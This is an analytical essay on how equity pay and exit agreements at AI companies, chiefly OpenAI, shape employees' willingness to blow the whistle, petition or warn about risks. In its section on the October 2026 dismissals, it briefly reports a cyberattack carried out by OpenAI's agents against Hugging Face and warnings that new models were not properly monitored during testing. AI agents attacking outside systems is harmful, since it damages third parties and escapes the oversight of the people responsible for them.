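Suppose the engineer from the earlier example resigns after two years, with $720,000 of vested equity and $720,000 unvested. On ordinary terms she forfeits the unvested half and can then say what she likes, as long as she doesn't reveal trade secrets. If the company can also cancel the vested half, a public warning could cost her the $720,000 she had already earned.

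### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI claimed this power over its former staff, who held profit participation units. The journalist Kelsey Piper uncovered the terms for the news site Vox. They worked in four steps:

1. A termination letter told the departing employee that she was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep her vested units, according to a passage of Piper's report that the blogger Hasnain quotes.
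2. The exit agreement contained a non-disparagement promise, meaning that she would never criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life. It also forbade her to reveal that the promise existed.
3. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, she could lose all her vested units, as Piper wrote in the report excerpted by Willison (2024). The founding documents of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI almost unlimited discretion to cancel them.
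4. The same documents let OpenAI exclude her from tender offers.

Even if OpenAI never cancelled a former employee's units, it could hurt her by excluding her from tender offers, because she would have nobody to sell them to. If $720,000 of units stayed unsellable for five years and their price did not change, an investor who discounts future money at 15% a year would value them at about $358,000 today.

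In two cases that Piper examined, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Many companies pay severance in return for a promise not to criticise them, but OpenAI offered only what the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

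### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on AI governance. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. The New York Times put his vested equity at about $1.7 million. Losing it would have left his family with about $300,000, if it made up 85% of their net worth, as he estimated.

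He had already lost his unvested units by resigning. He was also willing to give up the $1.7 million to stay free to criticise the company, and he could not have known that he would get to keep it. His refusal is therefore better evidence of how much he valued speaking freely than his resignation alone.

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the post.

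On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them.

The message did not settle who could sell shares. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current staff sell up to $10 million of shares each in a tender offer but limited some former staff to $2 million. The company then said both groups would have the same limit and sell at the same time.

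OpenAI says it never cancelled vested equity. That may well be true, but the clause could still have kept staff quiet, because OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel the equity of people who complied. Nobody has published how many people signed, and those who did were forbidden to mention it.

#### Who knew about the clause

Altman signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 that contained the powers over vested equity, Business Insider reported, citing Vox. Executives sign many long documents, so his signature shows that he approved the terms but not that he read them.

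Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, has less of an excuse. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month before the scandal, but he had signed a termination letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence.

In an April 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much Altman knew, according to Fortune (2025). The declaration supported a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, so he may have had an interest in damaging a competitor. The documents support his accusation but don't prove it.

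### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. They asked companies to accept four commitments:

- to make no agreement that bans criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit"
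- to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The request about pay covers only vested benefits. It would have protected Kokotajlo's $1.7 million, and it should also stop companies from excluding critics from tender offers, since exclusion hinders a vested benefit even though it doesn't remove it. An employee who speaks out, loses her job and forfeits her unvested shares would be protected only if the promise on retaliation covers her.

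In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and tell the company before they contacted regulators. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff waive such rewards.

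OpenAI answered that its policy protected staff who made lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint. That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns.

The scandal also led Anthropic to change its practice. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on an online forum in July 2024 that Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. He said the company had begun removing them, would let people reveal that they had signed one, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. These clauses came with severance pay, and there is no sign that Anthropic ever threatened vested equity.

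### Do options discourage whistleblowing?

Equity could keep employees quiet even without a contract clause requiring silence. If a company is hiding something that would lower its share price, staff with options would lose money by revealing it. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether companies accused of misleading investors had granted more options to ordinary staff, and whether those grants were associated with less whistleblowing.

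The researchers studied 663 companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over their financial reports between 1996 and 2011. They compared each company's grants during the alleged misreporting with grants at similar companies and with its own grants in other years.

| Companies | Average options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused of misreporting | 2.49% |
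| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Accused, with no employee whistleblower | 2.44% |
| Accused, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |

Accused companies where nobody blew the whistle had therefore granted about 78% more options than those where someone did. Fortune (2017) reported that accused companies granted 14% more options than other companies, and that their grants fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped. In the table's averages, the gap between accused and other companies is 54%, so the 14% figure presumably adjusts for other differences between them.

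Call and colleagues concluded that companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. The drop in option grants after the misreporting ended fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that a company with an inflated share price can use options to attract staff cheaply until the truth comes out and the price falls. Fast-growing companies may also pay in options because they are short of cash, while facing pressure to exaggerate their profits.

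The accounting scholar Richard Sloan, in a published discussion of the paper, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and said further work had to rule out other explanations. The study is also limited to companies that ended up in court. If options had kept some frauds hidden for good, the study would miss those companies and underestimate the effect.

Rajgopal also blamed fear of dismissal and a poor company culture. In AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016), he cited the American bank Wells Fargo, where about 5,300 employees took part in a fake-accounts scandal. He said fear for their jobs had kept everyone there from speaking up. In fact, some had spoken up, and the bank had fired several of them, so the fear is easy to understand.

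The form of equity may matter too. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out an argument that shares should encourage reporting, because long-term shareholders lose less if someone stops a fraud early. It also cites a 2018 study in which Rose, Brink and Norman found that unrestricted stock made people less willing to report, possibly because those who can sell at any time hope to do so before the news breaks. If so, AI company staff could become less willing to report problems as their lock-ups end, although they would also be better able to afford losing their jobs.

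These findings may not fully carry over to AI safety. A false profit figure inflates the share price, so exposing it is almost certain to lower the price. A report that a model is dangerous may have little effect on the price, or a large one if it leads to a pause. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, which can make up for lost equity. Nobody offers a comparable reward for reporting a dangerous AI model if no securities law was broken.

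### What the law protects in December 2026

Whistleblower laws mainly protect jobs. None of the four below mentions an employee's shares or options by name.

| Law | Whom staff may tell | How it could protect equity |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, for companies listed in the United States | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Courts can order whatever makes the employee whole |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Regulators, Congress, supervisors | Damages could include lost shares |
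| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | It bans retaliation in general terms |
| EU whistleblower directive | The employer, public authorities and sometimes the public | It bans retaliation that causes financial loss |

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, while OpenAI's staff generally lack it because their company is still private. The Act would cover an employee who reports that Anthropic misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who reports a model she considers reckless to build if the company has told investors the truth about it.

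Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect reports that AI poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company had broken no law. It would also bar companies from making staff sign these rights away, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from going to a regulator. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

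SB 53 has applied to frontier AI developers in California since January 2026. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of lawbreaking.

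Cancelling a whistleblower's vested shares would very probably count as retaliation under SB 53. Unvested shares are harder to claim. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court held that an employee who resigned before his restricted stock vested had no right to it as wages. A dismissed whistleblower could still claim the lost shares as damages, but she would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal.

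The EU's directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It comes closest to protecting equity, because the retaliation it bans includes financial loss and loss of income. It also covers former staff, and no contract can waive its protections. It can also protect people who go public, for instance when there is imminent danger. But it applies only to suspected breaches of EU law, and it may do little for someone employed in San Francisco.

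All four laws deal with what an employer does to a whistleblower, so none would compensate her if her own warning lowered the value of her shares.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack.

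Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company denied firing them over safety or for speaking out. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR, 2026).

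The inquiry reportedly began after a press article in September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

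In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within their jobs. They said Balesni had discussed his work with board members and top executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material outside.

Each also described the reason they were given. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it and had reported the mistake within minutes (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety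 team members*).

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the violations. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed staff outside the safety teams for similar messages. The researchers also feared that the company would use the affair as a reason to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations whose assessors would work inside the company.

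SB 53 may not help them much. METR and Greenblatt are not among the people the act allows staff to tell. Balesni's talks with executives and board members might qualify, but only if they concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act and contributed to his dismissal.

#### What happened to their equity

Neither OpenAI nor the three researchers appear to have publicly discussed the researchers' equity. The three presumably lost whatever had not vested. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, and the other two seem to have joined that year or later. If their first grants vested over four years, more than half of each grant was still unvested when they left.

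Their vested equity should be safe if OpenAI keeps its 2024 promise, but that promise concerned the old profit units, which the company has since replaced with stock. Some companies' stock plans allow them to cancel even vested options after a dismissal for serious misconduct, and OpenAI's current terms don't seem to be public. The three criticised the company openly within a week of losing their jobs, so either they hadn't signed an agreement to stay silent or they were willing to break one.

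In April 2024, while the old exit terms still applied, OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he gave up close to $1 million in equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement.

Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If staff believe her, their unvested equity also depends on staying quiet. An employee with two years of vesting left would lose about $3 million if fired, based on OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025. The power to dismiss can therefore have much the same effect on current staff as the old clause had on those who left.

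On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). According to their letter, two employees had warned months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the letter publicly.

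## The 2023 OpenAI petition and other staff campaigns

Most warnings from AI company staff come from a few people at a time, but in November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI took the same public position within a day. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, 747 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned and the directors resigned. At the time, staff were about to sell shares at a price investors seemed unwilling to pay without him.

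Some critics of equity pay see the petition as proof that money determines what staff will accept. Participants have given other reasons, several of them under oath in Musk v. OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026 over the company's move away from its non-profit origins.

### From dismissal to return

OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. The six directors were Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had written a report at the request of other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. He and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

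The board told Altman he was fired at noon on Friday 17 November, San Francisco time, and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She had learned of the plan only the night before, and Microsoft, the largest investor, heard 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to GeekWire, which reconstructed the week from court exhibits and depositions. By Friday night, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers had resigned.

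Over the weekend, investors and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pressed for Altman's return. On Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a plan for a new Microsoft subsidiary that he could join. Most OpenAI staff, including Murati, publicly backed Altman that night, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*.

On Sunday, Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch who had long argued for caution about AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Shortly before midnight, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab.

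The letter appeared on Monday. Its signers accused the directors of a "lack [of] competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They wrote that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone. Sutskever apologised for his part in the dismissal and signed too. By the end of the day, 747 people had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

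On Tuesday, the two sides negotiated over a new board while Altman checked possible members with Nadella and his colleagues by text. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. By Wednesday 22 November, Toner and McCauley had lost their seats (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

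### What the share sale was worth

When the board fired Altman, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy equity from OpenAI's staff at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The South China Morning Post reported that Thrive had not yet sent the money but was proceeding on the assumption that Altman would return. According to Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, the sale would probably collapse without him.

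CNBC (2024) later explained that OpenAI had no plans to go public and was too expensive to acquire, so staff had no other way to get cash soon.

The size of the sale can be estimated from an earlier one. In April 2023, investors bought about 1% of OpenAI for $300 million, at a valuation of $29 billion. If staff had sold the same fraction at a valuation of $86 billion, they would have received about $890 million.

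Only some of the 770 could have taken part in the sale. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, according to press reports at the time, so at least half had joined since then. With a twelve-month cliff, they would have had no vested equity to sell. Dividing $890 million among the other 375 gives an average of $2.4 million each. A typical seller probably stood to get less, perhaps around $1 million, because the earliest employees held the most equity.

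Other estimates are similar in size. Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, said employees "were looking at millions of dollars each", according to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, an AI-written summary of a podcast interview. SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees each held units worth more than $10 million.

The newcomers also had money at stake. An engineer who joined in May 2023 with a grant worth $1 million at April's price would have held about $3 million on paper by November. None of it would have vested, and it would be worth little if OpenAI collapsed. Some investors were already considering writing their own stakes down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

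A week after Altman's return, CNBC (2023) reported that the sale was still on track at about $86 billion and that the deadline had moved to 5 January.

### Whether Microsoft would have matched the equity

If Microsoft would have replaced everything staff lost by leaving OpenAI, staff could have carried out their threat to leave without losing money. Fear of losing their equity would then be a poor explanation for why they insisted on Altman's return.

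Microsoft considered absorbing OpenAI's team and, according to GeekWire, estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, enough to match pay and unvested equity. Nadella confirmed the figure in a deposition. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) instead described a plan to acquire the equity stakes of employees who followed Altman, and attributed the estimate to an OpenAI co-founder.

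$25 billion divided among 770 people averages about $32 million each, but that average is misleading because a few people held very large stakes. Sutskever alone had $4 billion in vested shares when the board dismissed Altman, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), which reproduces an article from The Verge.

Staff knew much less than this when they signed. The letter mentioned only jobs. On Tuesday, after nearly everyone had signed, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, promised them roles that would match their compensation, as The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* reported. Pay at a technology company usually includes stock, so staff could have assumed the promise covered equity, but Scott didn't say that it did. There seems to be no public record of a written offer that included equity.

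According to a summary by Best of AI, Business Insider later reported that Microsoft had verbally agreed to match OpenAI employees' pay, but that many of them doubted it would do so in full, particularly for equity. Microsoft's own employees were angry about the offer because the company had recently laid people off and frozen salaries.

A hypothetical employee illustrates how much the promise matters. She has $6 million of OpenAI units and could sell $1 million of them in the tender offer.

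| Outcome | Cash from the sale | Stock she keeps or receives |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | $1 million | $5 million in OpenAI |
| The board wins, OpenAI loses 80% of its value and she stays | $0 | $1.2 million in OpenAI |
| She moves and Microsoft matches everything | $0 | $6 million in Microsoft, probably vesting over several years |
| She moves, Microsoft matches only her salary and OpenAI collapses | $0 | Almost nothing |

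An employee who trusted Microsoft's offer could sincerely threaten to leave. Even an employee who was bluffing because she doubted the offer had a financial reason to sign, since the threat might bring Altman back. The doubts about Microsoft's offer therefore affect whether the threat was genuine more than whether money encouraged people to sign.

Several current and former employees told Business Insider that the threat was a bluff, according to Wccftech. Most had little wish to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. The directors suspected a bluff, and on Monday they were prepared to test whether staff would really quit, The Irish Times reported.

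*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer had "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat and given Altman more leverage. Nadella said he made the offer because he expected staff to leave en masse and did not want recruiters to poach them. Microsoft thus had its own reason to keep the team together, which makes a generous match more plausible than staff assumed.

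### Five explanations

Each of the usual explanations for the petition makes different predictions about who would sign, and when.

| Explanation | Who should be keenest to sign | When support should grow | Who should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Long-serving staff with the most equity | When the share sale looks in danger | People with little or no equity |
| Loyalty to Altman | People he hired or worked with closely | At once, before any letter | People who thought him dishonest |
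| Anger at an unexplained decision | Staff at every level | After the board fails to give reasons | People who knew the reasons |
| Fear that the company and its mission would collapse | Staff who valued the work, including Altman's critics | After Microsoft hires Altman | People who thought OpenAI did more harm than good |
| Pressure from colleagues | Staff whose managers and friends had signed | When the count is already high | People planning to leave, or willing to stand out |

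#### The case for money

Business Insider reported that long-serving employees with the most influence and the most money at stake drafted the letter. Staff told its reporters that equity had been a significant factor. Hagey said employees believed their equity would be worthless if Altman left, because he held the relationships with investors.

The signature count fits this explanation less well. Suppose 375 employees had vested units to sell and 395 did not. By the final count, only 23 people had not signed. Even if all 23 had nothing to sell, 94% of the employees without vested units signed. Having something to sell could therefore have raised the signing rate by at most about six percentage points.

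This limit applies only to the sale. The newcomers had unvested grants, so there was no large group of employees without a financial interest to compare with the rest. And when another motive has already persuaded almost everyone, any effect of money is hard to detect.

A rival offer also gave researchers a way to protect their income without Altman. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that on Monday, Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the full cash and equity of researchers who resigned. No wave of departures to Salesforce followed. Researchers may have doubted this promise too, or cared about where they worked and who they worked with.

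#### Critics of Altman who signed

Loyalty probably explains the first resignations. Pachocki and his colleagues Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor quit on Friday in solidarity with Altman and Brockman, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. They quit before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and presumably put their own share sales at risk. But they may have expected Altman to start a new company that would hire them, so quitting would not necessarily have cost them money.

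Loyalty to Altman can't explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the petition. Murati had given the board some of its most detailed evidence against Altman, according to a passage from Hagey's book quoted by manton (2025). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she said in recorded testimony for the trial that he told different people opposite things and created "chaos". She still led her colleagues' revolt.

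Sutskever had written the report on which the directors partly relied, then signed the letter and voted to reinstate Altman. Asked why, he testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his change of side "a Hail Mary". His account is consistent with fear of collapse as the motive. But he also had $4 billion in shares, and staff had been pressing him all weekend to change sides. His testimony, given two and a half years later, cannot establish how much each of these influenced him, and he may not have known himself.

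Fear for the company is also different from fear for the mission. The signers complained that the directors had told executives letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The directors' position makes sense if OpenAI under a dishonest leader would make AI more dangerous. Most staff evidently thought the mission needed the company, and acting on that belief also protected their equity and jobs.

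#### The missing explanation

The directors told staff almost nothing that counted against Altman. They felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied evidence, according to Hagey, and they were counting on her to calm the employees. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book.

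McCauley testified that she and her fellow directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors heard this second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than a recording or an employee's own account of such a call.

According to PYMNTS, the signers complained that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations. Staff kept signing after Shear promised to hire an independent investigator. This is only weak evidence against the explanation that staff signed out of anger, since an investigation would have taken weeks to give them the reasons they wanted.

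Some of the board's reasons for firing Altman emerged much later. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors had also discovered that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which they had thought was part of the company. He said he did not benefit from it. Fewer staff might have signed the petition if they had known all this on 17 November. But by the time they learned it, Altman had been back for months and their equity was worth far more than in early 2023.

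#### Signatures through the day

Maginative updated its count on Monday as the letter spread.

| Time of the update | Signatures | Share of 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| First report | More than 500 | 65% |
| 11:45 | More than 650 | 84% |
| 14:11 | More than 700 | 91% |
| 18:58 | More than 737 | 96% |
| End of Monday, reported separately | 747 | 97% |

Pressure from colleagues probably mattered most to the later signers. Once 700 people had signed, the letter looked likely to succeed, and anyone who held out risked working under a reinstated Altman as one of a few dozen known dissenters. Signing by then carried almost no risk, because the board could not punish nine tenths of the company. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign.

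The count alone doesn't prove that staff signed under pressure. Some late signers may have been asleep or travelling when the letter began to circulate. Pressure is also a weaker explanation for the first 500, who could not yet know that almost everyone would join them, although they had seen most of their colleagues support Altman publicly on Saturday night.

Little is known about the 23 who did not sign. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the following April. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's account that he refused to join the demand for the board's resignation, and warns that this is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner did not sign even though he had close to $1 million in equity. No public evidence establishes that his refusal contributed to his dismissal.

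The evidence best supports a mixture of causes. Fear of collapse explains why people who distrusted Altman wanted him back, and the board's silence made their colleagues easier to recruit. Pressure then helped turn a large majority into near-unanimity. Equity gave almost everyone a reason to welcome Altman's return, but the signatures don't show how many people would have refused to sign without it.

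### Asking a company to give something up

Staff have also campaigned for changes that could lower the value of their equity. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5% of Alphabet's staff, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let its contract lapse, according to press reports at the time.

#### The 2026 letter on military use

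In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their systems in classified military work. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses.

More than 200 people had signed the open letter by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that when the number passed 450, almost 400 of the signers worked at Google and about half of all signers had given their names. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. By 10 March the total was nearly 900,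 according to Fortune (2026).

The 93 signatories were about 2% of OpenAI's staff, compared with the 97% who signed the 2023 letter. Many who didn't sign the later letter may have disagreed with it, trusted their leaders to negotiate, or not seen it, so the low share doesn't show that the rest put money first. The 2023 letter also concerned everyone's job, while most employees would never work on a military contract.

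The direct financial cost to signers was also small. OpenAI had won a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million, or 0.04% of the company's $500 billion valuation that October. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose about $4,000 if OpenAI's value fell by the full amount of the contract.

Government retaliation could cost much more. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company's refusal. If similar treatment cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the same employee would lose $500,000. Signers were therefore asking their employers to accept a serious risk and to pass up business that Anthropic's exclusion had made available.

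The campaign had little visible success. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, and rival labs pursued or expanded defence deals while the letters circulated, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. However, the signers had asked their companies to refuse two uses, not all military work. A contract that ruled out both uses would have met their demand, so a signed deal does not by itself prove that the campaign failed.

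Some staff went further. Fortune reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy, and that employees of rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft made a broader demand that included openness about contracts with immigration agencies.

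#### Calls for a slower pace

A slowdown would affect equity much more than losing one contract would. Even so, more than 1,000 employees signed the July 2026 petition for a slowdown, though the petition called only for one that would also bind competitors.

Senior staff made similar appeals in September. Pachocki, who had quit in support of Altman in 2023 and was now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying China would not pause. As of early December, no government appears to have taken the kind of measure the petition asked for.

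Pachocki could want Altman in charge and also want the company to go more slowly, so a signature supporting Altman in 2023 does not show what the signer thought about speed.

| Campaign | What staff asked for | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to work on Project Maven | About 4,000 | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Altman's return and a new board | 747 of about 770 staff | Altman returned and three of the four directors lost their seats |
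| Former and current AI staff, June 2024 | A right to warn the public about risks | 13 | Some companies changed their policies |
| Google and OpenAI, early 2026 | Refusal of two military uses | Nearly 900 by 10 March | OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract, and rivals pursued others |
| Several AI companies, July 2026 | Government support for a coordinated slowdown | More than 1,000 | No such measure so far |

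#### Threats and alternative employers

Besides their numbers, the signers of the 2023 petition had the advantage that one of the world's richest companies wanted to hire them to continue the same work if they carried out their threat to leave together. Staff who want their company to slow down have no comparable backer. A competitor would gain by hiring them only if they went back to building AI, and a safety charity could not pay 700 people what OpenAI did.

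Money can affect a staff petition even when the signers never think about their own shares. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it had a reason to make the staff's threat to leave credible. Investors would be unlikely to do the same for a petition that asked a company to forgo profits.

The 2018 Google campaign succeeded with a far smaller share of the staff than signed the OpenAI petition, and without a rival employer offering them jobs. But Google employees were asking a very profitable company to give up one modest contract. Their success is weaker evidence of whether staff could get a company that depends on staying ahead to delay its main product.

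### What near-unanimity can show

A petition is evidence about motives only when different motives would lead people to act differently. If 97% of staff would have signed out of concern for the mission and 96% would have signed for the money, a 97% signature rate is almost no evidence of which motive they had. If only 40% of people without equity would have signed, the petition would be strong evidence about the effect of equity, but OpenAI had no sizeable group of staff without equity.

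The order of signatures might still help test the money explanation. If the organisers recorded when each person signed, researchers could compare those times with hiring dates and holdings. Early signatures from staff with the most equity to sell would support the explanation, especially if teammates with smaller grants signed later. Long-serving staff also knew Altman better, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

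The petition was also not a vote on speed. Reports at the time described disagreements between Altman and some directors over how quickly to develop and sell AI, but the directors publicly accused him of not being candid. Shear wrote that they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Staff rejected both a more cautious chief executive and a board that would not explain itself.

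The 2023 petition shows that the board's legal control was not enough to make Altman's dismissal last. The directors had the power to dismiss him, and the three outsiders held no equity in OpenAI that could influence them. They gave way because the staff and Microsoft, the largest investor, could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. A board that ordered a long pause could face the same threat, whatever the motives behind it.

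A board could make the staff's response easier to interpret by first guaranteeing that any pending share sale would go ahead no matter who ran the company. OpenAI's directors could not promise this in 2023, because the money was coming from Thrive, which was counting on Altman.

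## Mission loyalty and the 2025 bidding war for researchers

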